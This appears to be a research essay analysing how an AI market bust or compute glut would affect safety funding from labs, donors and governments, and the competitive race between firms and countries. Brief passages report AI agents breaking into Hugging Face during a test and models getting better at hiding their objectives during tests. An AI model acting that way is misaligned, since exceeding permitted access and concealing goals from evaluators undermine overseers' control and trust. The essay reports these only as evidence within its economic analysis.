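By the Wachters' figures, these four companies and Oracle will have spent about $1.14 trillion on capex in 2025 and 2026. If 57 percent of that went to chips and servers, writing off half their value would mean a loss of about $320 billion. That is less than seven months of the four companies' cash from operations. The write-down would also take no new cash, because the companies have already paid for most of the equipment.

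Lost rent and unavoidable bills are a greater threat because they do reduce cash. If Anthropic stopped making its minimum payments of $34 billion a year to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, more than half of the $62 billion would disappear. S&P's forecast is even more pessimistic, perhaps partly because it covers the heavy spending planned for the last quarter of 2026.

The four companies could free about $180 billion, five times the lost rent, by cutting this year's planned capex by a quarter, though purchase commitments would limit how quickly they could do it. Much of the loss would then fall on chip makers, construction companies and neoclouds that had counted on their orders. Oracle would find it harder to protect itself this way, because it has far less cash coming in from other businesses and its credit rating is already one step above junk.

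## How a bust would affect spending on AI safety

If AI companies cut their spending, AI safety researchers could lose funding, just as chip makers and builders could lose business. Most of the money for safety research comes from AI labs and from donors who own technology and AI shares. Funding for government institutes depends much less on AI companies' valuations.

### What labs spend

Labs don't normally separate safety research from other research in their accounts, so an estimate of safety spending has to start from compute. Dean assumes that the leading company in AI 2027 gives 3 percent of its internal workloads to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Internal workloads include generating training data, running experiments and running AI systems that do research, but not training runs or serving customers.

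| Leading company in AI 2027 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | $5.4B | $12.5B | $30B | $120B |
| Internal workloads, share of compute | 25% | 28% | 30% | 47–63% |
| Alignment, share of internal workloads | 5% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Compute for alignment (calculated) | $68M | $140M | $270M | $2.0B |

Dean's best guess is that alignment gets 0.9 percent of the company's compute in 2026 and 1.7 percent in 2027, when compute shifts from training and customers to internal work. These shares exclude researchers' pay. The company spends roughly another $4 billion on monitoring its models in 2027. At the 2026 share, Anthropic would have spent about $90 million of its $9.9 billion third-quarter compute bill on alignment.

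Anthropic says it keeps safety research in-house because the research has commercial as well as public value (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The budget for this research therefore depends on sales and investors. Anthropic also told investors that its models do a growing share of the work (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026), so compute makes up more and more of the budget.

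### What donors give

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the main funders of AI safety outside the labs. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set it up. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million.

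Grantees will spend some of that money over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers, is due to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is due to get $68 million over three. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic. They moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). This reduces their conflict of interest, but the stake will still lose value if Anthropic's share price falls.

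The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is far richer but has given much less to date. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, for a total of $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It granted about $41 million that year, or 2.5 cents for every $100 of assets. Its giving has since increased, with $1 billion of grants approved in eight months and several hundred million dollars paid out, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026).

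Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's money is for safety. The foundation lists "AI resilience" as one of three priority programs, and medical research is another. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits that provide community services, arts and journalism. 新浪财经's *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (2026), an AI-written summary of public information, says the foundation initially promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience together and has no minimum yearly payout.

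### Anthropic's pledges after the listing

Anthropic went public on November 18, 2026, at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It has put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion to charity, and the company will add up to three shares for each one they give. The seven founders have separately promised 80 percent of their own shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) shows how the value of the fund, the employee pledges and the company match changed with the share price in the days after the listing. The last row of the table applies a 70 percent fall in the share price.

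| Share price | Fund, employees' pledges and company match | Founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offering) | $136B | $112B |
| $87.64 (November 23) | $144B | $118B |
| $26.29 (70 percent lower) | $43B | $35B |

Even $43 billion is over 40 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. But Anthropic has not set the fund aside for safety. The uses Anthropic suggests are large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Employees choose their own causes, and some prefer global health or animal welfare.

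The money is also slow to arrive. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The company has not said when it will pay out the fund.

Anthropic had already let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The company had just raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. A donor who sold then and bought government bonds is safe from an AI crash, but has missed a roughly fourfold rise in Anthropic's valuation since then.

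### Government institutes

Governments pay for safety institutes out of their general budgets. In 2023, Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute. These are early sums rather than current budgets, but they are small compared with what private donors now give.

### Todd's warning

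Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued in 2024 that a crash in AI shares would hurt safety work by shrinking donors' wealth and damaging the credibility of people who had warned about AI.

Todd thought a crash was quite possible even if the technology kept improving. Nvidia's shares had fallen about 60 percent in 2022. Option prices in 2024 implied roughly a 15 percent chance that they would halve within a year, though another reading of the same prices gives about 5 percent. Todd suggested that investors could sell off AI stocks if AI revenue failed to double in a year. Other speculative investments would probably fall at the same time, so donors could not count on the rest of their wealth to make up the loss.

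Suppose a donor has $10 billion, half of it in AI shares. The donor gives away 5 percent a year and has already promised $250 million for next year.

| | Before | AI shares fall 70% | Other investments also fall 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $5.0B | $1.5B | $1.5B |
| Other investments | $5.0B | $5.0B | $4.0B |
| Total | $10.0B | $6.5B | $5.5B |
| Yearly giving at 5% | $500M | $325M | $275M |
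| Left for new grants | $250M | $75M | $25M |

The donor's wealth falls by 35 percent in the milder case, but the money for new grants falls by 70 percent. Organizations with existing multi-year grants would be fairly safe, but new ones would struggle to start. If the AI shares had quadrupled before the crash, from $1.25 billion to $5 billion, the donor would still end up slightly richer than before the boom.

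A similar cut would be less damaging than it sounds because safety funding has grown so much since Todd wrote. If Coefficient Giving reduced its commitments by 35 percent from $1 billion, it would still commit almost four times as much as in 2024. It also says that staff time, rather than money, is the main limit on its grants.

The greater danger is that organizations expand expecting donations that never come. Coefficient Giving is encouraging grantees to grow partly because it expects many new donations, though it says the amount and timing are unclear. If a safety nonprofit doubled its staff in 2026 and Anthropic's shares then fell 70 percent before employees could sell, the nonprofit might have to lay off its new staff. Something similar happened in 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and its founders' charitable fund left grantees without money they had been promised. FTX's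 founder had committed fraud, but the grantees' mistake was depending on a young company that could lose its value.

Todd also worried that people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists, or like people who had fallen for another bubble. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* similarly predicts that funders and journalists would lose interest and talented young people would stay away, partly because labs have used talk of dangerous AI to impress investors. The essay advises researchers to emphasize harm that AI systems already cause.

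That advice is easier to follow now than when Todd gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A fall in share prices would not weaken that evidence, though many people might stop paying attention to it.

### What companies have cut under pressure

Twitter, though not an AI lab, cut this kind of work when it was in financial trouble. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 with about $13 billion of debt and soon laid off roughly half the staff, including a team that studied harm from the company's algorithms. Musk said Twitter was losing $4 million a day. But he also disagreed with the previous managers about what Twitter should police, so we can't tell how much of the decision was about money.

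Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. Microsoft was very profitable at the time and kept a separate office for responsible AI. The newsletter Platformer reported that a manager had earlier told the team that executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Competition seems a better explanation for this cut than financial strain.

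OpenAI let down its safety researchers while investors were eager to fund the company. In July 2023 it promised a new alignment team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get compute.

OpenAI's finances are weaker in 2026, with costs about twice its revenue. Yet in September it committed $1 billion to help operators of essential American services defend against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The commitment followed the Hugging Face incident, so public scrutiny may explain it. The $1 billion includes access to OpenAI's own AI tools, which may cost the company much less than their list price.

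These cases suggest that competition and managers' priorities can matter as much as a company's finances. But none of them involved a frontier lab whose sales had collapsed, so they provide little evidence about a severe bust.

A lab in that position might have plenty of compute for safety but too little money for staff. Suppose it owes $70 billion a year for compute whether or not it uses it, normally uses 40 percent of that compute to serve customers, and their usage falls by 30 percent. That would leave $8.4 billion of compute idle each year, 13 times what alignment would get at Dean's share for 2026. Giving some of it to safety researchers would cost the lab almost nothing if nobody else wanted it. But the lab might prefer to sublet it or use it to train a better model to win customers back, and it might already have dismissed the researchers who could have used it.

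### Why a bust might help

Safety nonprofits compete with labs for staff and compute, so a bust would make both cheaper. Suppose a nonprofit spends $5 million on salaries and $5 million on compute. If salaries fall by 20 percent and the price of renting compute falls by half, the same staff and compute would cost $6.5 million. The nonprofit could therefore absorb the same 35 percent cut as the donor in the example without doing less work.

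Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that many lab employees could do more good by starting projects of their own. Layoffs in a bust would make some of these employees available. The benefit would depend on whether donors still had money to hire them and whether the labs laid off people with suitable skills.

Slower progress would also give researchers more time. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* describes this as the biggest advantage of a bust. It argues that a bust would mean AGI was further away, because there would be no bubble if today's language models were a quick path to AGI. Researchers could meanwhile use the existing models in their own work.

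That conclusion doesn't follow from every kind of bust. The essay itself accepts that AI could transform the economy even if AI companies never earn back their investment. If a price war ruined the labs while their models kept improving, researchers would gain little time even though investors lost money.

Any delay in AI progress might also come too late to make up for the lost funding. Todd later pointed out that past investment has already locked in a lot of growth in compute, so cuts in capex might take a couple of years to slow progress. Donors, however, could lose a third of their wealth in a week. Safety researchers might then have less money for two years while AI systems improved about as fast as before. Todd also noted that borrowing now pays for more of the compute than it did when he first wrote, which makes a fall in investment more likely after a crash.

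Labs may have a commercial reason to protect some safety work. An investment commentary from inter.capital claims that published safety research and a corporate structure with a public purpose have made Anthropic the default choice in finance, law, defense and healthcare. This is an investor's sales argument and doesn't measure how much business the research brought in. But reliability is clearly worth money, because employers can pay far more for an agent that rarely fails.

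Customers are less likely to pay for research on dangers they cannot see. A bank will notice if an agent enters the wrong payment, but it probably won't notice if a model hides its objectives during tests. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at hiding their objectives this way. A lab that cut every project without a paying customer could lose its research on deception even if it kept its work on accuracy.

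### Overbuilding without a bust

Safety budgets could keep growing if companies build too much compute but investors keep paying for it. If alignment's share of compute spending stayed at 0.9 percent, a lab that spends $70 billion a year on compute would put $630 million toward alignment. At $117 billion a year, the average compute bill Anthropic faces from late 2027 through 2030, that would rise to $1.05 billion.

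The same bills make it more expensive to delay a release for safety testing. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a month and need $800 million of compute a month to serve its customers. If the lab pays only for the compute it uses, a three-month delay costs it $3.6 billion in lost profit. If it has already reserved the compute, it must pay for it anyway, so the delay costs the full $6 billion of revenue, two thirds more for equally useful tests. The lab could recover some of the reserved compute's value by using it for research or for the tests.

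Shareholders add to the pressure for a quick release. If a delay lowered Anthropic's share price by 10 percent, the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match would together lose about $14 billion in value, so employees and charities would both have reason to hope for a quick release. This conflict of interest is a common objection to funding safety research with AI shares. The usual defense is that donors who hold these shares will have the most money when AI is advancing fastest and the research is most urgent.

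Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some room to resist pressure to cut safety spending. Anthropic tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless its competitors do.

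Investors may not welcome that room either. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some could value Anthropic's shares less because of its public purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asks job applicants how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Asking this may help it hire people who would accept that decision, but it doesn't reduce what Anthropic owes for compute.

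### What would protect safety budgets

Reserves would help most in the first years after a crash. A funder that wants to give $1 billion a year could keep $2 billion in cash and short-term government bonds, which would cover the roughly two years when AI might keep advancing at its old speed. Funders holding reserves would miss some gains if AI shares kept rising, as the employees who sold in February did. Anthropic's staff could build similar reserves by selling part of their pledged shares once they are allowed to, or by donating those shares to a charity that sells them immediately.

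A nonprofit can protect itself by asking for several years of funding up front and by waiting to hire permanent staff until pledged money arrives. A three-year grant paid in yearly installments is safer than a one-year grant, but it still depends on the funder having the money in the third year.

Earmarking funds protects safety spending only if the company cannot easily take the money back. OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to its alignment team but later disbanded the team. Anthropic owns its Public Benefit Fund outright, so it can switch between kinds of giving but also keeps control of the money. A lab could offer stronger protection by giving cash irrevocably to an independent research organization, or by signing a contract that reserves a fixed amount of compute for outside safety researchers. A gift of the lab's own shares would lose value in the same crash that threatened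 the lab's internal budget.

Public money is the best protection for AI safety funding against a fall in AI shares, though governments also cut spending in recessions. A program of $500 million a year would replace about half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, and would take less than 0.01 percent of the US federal budget. Congress could more easily set up such a program before a crash than after one, when tax revenue would be lower and AI might seem less urgent.

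## How a glut or a bust would change the race between companies and countries

Some people expect AI companies to keep building even if customers never cover the cost, because each company fears its rivals. If they do, weak sales might change who leads in AI without slowing its progress much.

### Why rivals build without expecting a return

Suppose companies A and B each have a business worth $100 billion. A new data center costs $60 billion and brings no new customers to the industry, but a company that builds one alone takes $80 billion of business from its rival.

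| | B builds | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | A has $40B, B has $40B | A has $120B, B has $20B |
| A waits | A has $20B, B has $120B | A has $100B, B has $100B |

A is $20 billion better off if it builds, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both build, and each ends up with $40 billion instead of the $100 billion it would have kept if neither had built.

Both companies would do better to wait if the data center cost $90 billion, more than the $80 billion of business at stake. They would also wait if a price war shrank that business to $50 billion.

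Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting," according to a column in The Sun Malaysia. The column compares cloud companies to the European phone companies that overpaid for 3G licenses. AI developers do seem to have a lot to lose from underinvesting. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that a developer that stopped releasing models would lose almost nine tenths of its market share within a year. The same paper finds that the race leads to too little investment, because a small improvement in a model is worth 17 percent more to society than to the firm that makes it. But that result assumes rivals' strategies stay fixed, so it leaves out how one developer's building pushes others to build.

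Labs also race despite the danger. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position. Each firm keeps developing as long as another year of work would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the yearly risk of a disaster that ruins both. Once the risk is higher, each would stop if the other did. Both stop if each can immediately see what the other is doing, but if they find out too slowly, both may keep developing until disaster.

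Because the firms compare percentages, a crash that halved all profits would not make them stop any sooner in this model. The crash would change when they stop only if it reduced the extra business that a better AI system wins. But the model leaves out the cost of compute, which a firm without profits might be unable to pay.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that greater danger gives neither side in a race to AGI a reason to wait. He assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and that a disaster would hurt both sides equally, whoever caused it. The market for agents does not fit the first assumption so far, since OpenAI is in second place with about $50 billion of annualized revenue. Tan's result may still apply to the race for AGI, and one of his remedies is to make the winner share the prize.

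### Who could keep building with their own money

The operations of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta brought in $577 billion over the year to September. If nobody would lend to these companies or buy new shares in them, that sum would still cover about 79 percent of the capex they plan for 2026. They would have to stop paying dividends, and they could not afford the trillion dollars they will probably spend in 2027.

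They already need some outside money. In the second quarter, they and Oracle together began to spend more on capex than their operations brought in, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The Next Web (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the five companies' capex is growing about 70 percent a year, while their cash from operations is growing 23 percent. Oracle is the most exposed. It spent $55.7 billion on capex in the year to May and brought in $32 billion of cash from operations, according to Euronext.

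Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. According to UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade*, Alphabet then planned even more capex for 2026 while reporting its first quarter of negative free cash flow, and its shares fell. A company in a race would behave this way. David Eiswert, of the investment firm T. Rowe Price, also thinks building is the best choice whatever rivals do, and expects the spending to continue for two or three years before its first real test.

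The labs could not replace the hyperscalers, even though OpenAI and Anthropic each hold about $130 billion in cash. xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

So advertising, retail and ordinary cloud computing could keep funding the buildout at somewhat over half a trillion dollars a year without AI revenue. The faster growth in AI 2027 needs either paying AI customers or investors who expect those customers to come.

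### How much compute changes the pace

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a way to estimate how a glut or a bust would affect research. Its model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Customers' payments do not affect the labs' choices in the model, so it describes a pure race.

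A lab in the model takes 18 months if it uses half its compute for research and its compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. The model's equation also gives the time for other amounts of compute, though Gan does not model a glut or a bust.

| Compute available for research | Time taken (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18 months |
| Starts at twice the amount, then doubles every six months | 14 months |
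| Doubles every six months for a year, then stays flat | 19 months |
| Stays flat from the start | 32 months |
| Falls by half at the start, then stays flat | 45 months |

The 18-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, so the differences between the rows are more useful than the number of months in each.

### A boom with spare capacity

If investors keep paying for data centers that customers don't fill, training gets cheaper. A lab that rents 100,000 H100s for 90 days pays about $590 million at October's price of $2.74 an hour. At 50 cents, it would pay $108 million. A leading lab that has already reserved its chips can use the idle ones for research agents at almost no extra cost. If using them doubled the lab's research compute, it would finish in 14 months instead of 18.

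Nearly everyone would race faster, and newcomers would speed up the most. They could rent compute at the new low price, while the leaders would still be paying the prices they agreed to during the shortage. Gan finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, so new entrants would also push the leaders to go faster.

Low token prices speed up research only if they leave chips idle, so a price war that filled the chips could slow it down. If token prices halved and customers bought twice as many tokens, a lab would earn the same revenue, but serving customers would take 80 percent of its compute instead of the 40 percent that Dylan Patel estimates. The share left for research and training would fall from 60 to 20 percent.

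### A bust

In a bust, labs that could not raise money would have to shrink, merge or sell themselves. The most likely buyers would be the hyperscalers, which already own most of the world's AI compute and large stakes in the labs. A few companies would then control both the best models and the chips that run them.

The race would slow for these survivors. With less business at stake, they would have less reason to build, and lenders would not pay for it. If their compute stopped growing, the same research would take 32 months. By Gan's result, each should also race less hard with fewer rivals. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a company with no rivals would keep developing until the danger outweighed its own gain.

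Cheaper chips could help companies and governments with cash catch up somewhat. If nearly new $50,000 chips sold for $10,000, a small lab with $1 billion could buy 100,000 of them instead of 20,000. Under Gan's assumptions, five times the compute would make its research about 2.2 times as fast. A government could buy a million chips for $10 billion, though it would also need buildings, power and people who know how to train models.

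### A slow correction

Share prices could also fall gradually over a year or two while companies paid for their existing orders but stopped placing new ones, as British railway companies did in the late 1840s. In the table, a lab whose compute stops growing after a year finishes only about a month late.

The leading labs would notice little at first, and their research would slow only after the last of the chips they had ordered arrived. Startups without reserved chips would fall behind sooner, because they would need to raise money while investors were becoming cautious.

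### Whether China would gain

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (December 2025), from the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that China could gain from an American bust. Chinese AI depends on a mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital, so a stock market crash might hurt it less. Many Chinese developers also make small, cheap open models and focus on practical uses.

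American companies might raise prices and keep only the customers who could afford them. Chinese companies could then win much of the market in developing countries, as they did with mobile phones and solar panels. A government that had built Chinese AI into its networks and public services would find it expensive to switch.

Chatham House also expects American labs to turn to military customers, because the government is a more reliable buyer than consumers in a bust. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Much larger contracts would be needed to offset a bust. If OpenAI and Anthropic lost 30 percent of their $131 billion in annualized sales, the Pentagon would have to spend about $39 billion a year to make up the loss, nearly 50 times the combined limit of the four contracts.

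Chatham House's argument is partly out of date, because agents have become far better at completing real freelance projects since it thought language models had reached a plateau. A surplus of chips in a bust would also push prices down, whereas Chatham House predicted higher American prices. Buyers in Africa or South Asia might run Chinese open models on cheap American chips, which would spread Chinese technology but earn its developers little.

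Chinese labs also start with fewer chips. The four Chinese companies in TrendForce's count spend roughly $100 billion in 2026, a little over a tenth of the total. The United States has also just restricted their remote access to American chips. Chatham House expects a bust might lead to further export controls, though smuggling limits how well they work. Chip makers with unsold stock would probably lobby for looser ones.

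How far China could catch up in an American bust depends on whether its own compute keeps growing. Suppose a Chinese lab starts six months after an American one with a quarter of the compute. In Gan's model, the American lab finishes in month 18 in a boom, but in month 32 if its compute stays flat. The Chinese lab finishes in month 33 if its compute doubles every six months, so an American bust would nearly close the gap. If the Chinese lab's compute stayed flat too, it would need more than five years. China therefore has a better chance of gaining customers abroad than of taking the lead in research, unless it can make or import many more advanced chips.

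### Government stakes and rescues

American officials ruled out a financial backstop for AI companies in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). By the summer of 2026 they were discussing ownership instead. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that each leading AI company give the government 5 percent of its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax paid in shares, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). As of early July, Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

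CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026) reports that President Trump has also raised the idea of investing in Nvidia. In several cases, the administration has taken a stake in a company instead of offering it a bailout or grant, according to a May 2026 Fortune article. A rescue of an AI lab might take the same form.

The Decoder and Senator Elizabeth Warren, whose warnings Quartz describes, both point out that Altman's proposal would give the government a reason to rescue a failing lab. At Anthropic's listing value of about $1.5 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $75 billion, which the government would lose if the company failed. The government would also have a financial reason to oppose rules that delayed the company's releases. The proposal would not be a bailout in itself, because a lab would receive no cash for the shares it gave away.

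A government rescue could restart a race between companies. In the example of companies A and B, neither builds when a data center costs $90 billion. If the government pays $30 billion toward each one, each company's cost falls back to $60 billion, and both build.

Opponents of a bailout are already trying to make one politically difficult. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue that Democrats could build a lasting majority after a crash, but only if they refused to help the industry.

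### Regulation after a crash

A law could slow the race much more than a bust. Gan estimates that limiting all labs to the same share of compute for research would stretch the 18 months to 69, compared with 32 if compute stopped growing. In the model, the limit would also cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent. In September 2026, Nvidia and five AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

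A crash might make a binding limit more likely. Remmelt Ellen (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argues that it would create a temporary opportunity for restrictions, because executives would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste. Ellen wants people who worry about AI to prepare for that moment, and thinks too many of them have taken positions inside institutions.

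In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects a crash to do more harm than good. Like Todd, he thinks it would discredit people who have warned about AI. Policies to prevent catastrophes would suffer because they depend on predictions of fast progress. Populists could still win support for crackdowns on technology companies, but Leicht doubts the crackdowns would be well designed. He also thinks companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of compute, so AI would keep advancing while politicians lost interest in it.

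The two largely agree that the industry would lose political protection, but they differ on what lawmakers would do with the opportunity. Laws about present harms, such as higher electricity bills or lost jobs, would probably become easier to pass. Limits on research compute would slow the race most, but they are harder to justify to someone who thinks AI has failed, so Leicht has the better argument about them.

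Leicht's case is weaker than when he wrote it, shortly after GPT-5 came out in 2025, because people who warn about AI can now cite the Hugging Face break-in. He advises them to keep quiet for a while after a crash, but if Ellen is right that the window would be short, they would miss it by waiting.

### Keeping the best models inside the labs

The labs may limit their own sales before any crash. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the companies' strongest models can be released safely. The report draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Staff are discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think the labs should stop training new ones. OpenAI says it has adopted safety requirements that could slow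 its releases. Anthropic says it may hold back even when that costs it money.

If Anthropic kept its new models to itself, customers might leave for better ones elsewhere. If that cut its annual revenue by half, to about $40 billion, it would lose about $54 billion in the first year, after paying $71 billion for compute and $23 billion in other costs. Its compute bills then rise to an average of $117 billion a year, so its $132 billion of cash would run out before the end of the second year, not counting the money from its public offering. If OpenAI held back too, fewer customers would leave, but Google and the makers of open models could still win some of them.

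A lab could recover part of the revenue by selling what its best model produces, such as a drug design or finished software, without letting customers use the model directly. Mills reports that some people favor such arrangements.

Withholding models would not necessarily slow the race. Companies could use the chips that had served customers for research instead, at least until they ran out of money. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Secrecy would also make a mutual pause harder. If Anthropic stopped training a model it had never announced, OpenAI might not find out for months, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a long enough delay can keep both companies racing.
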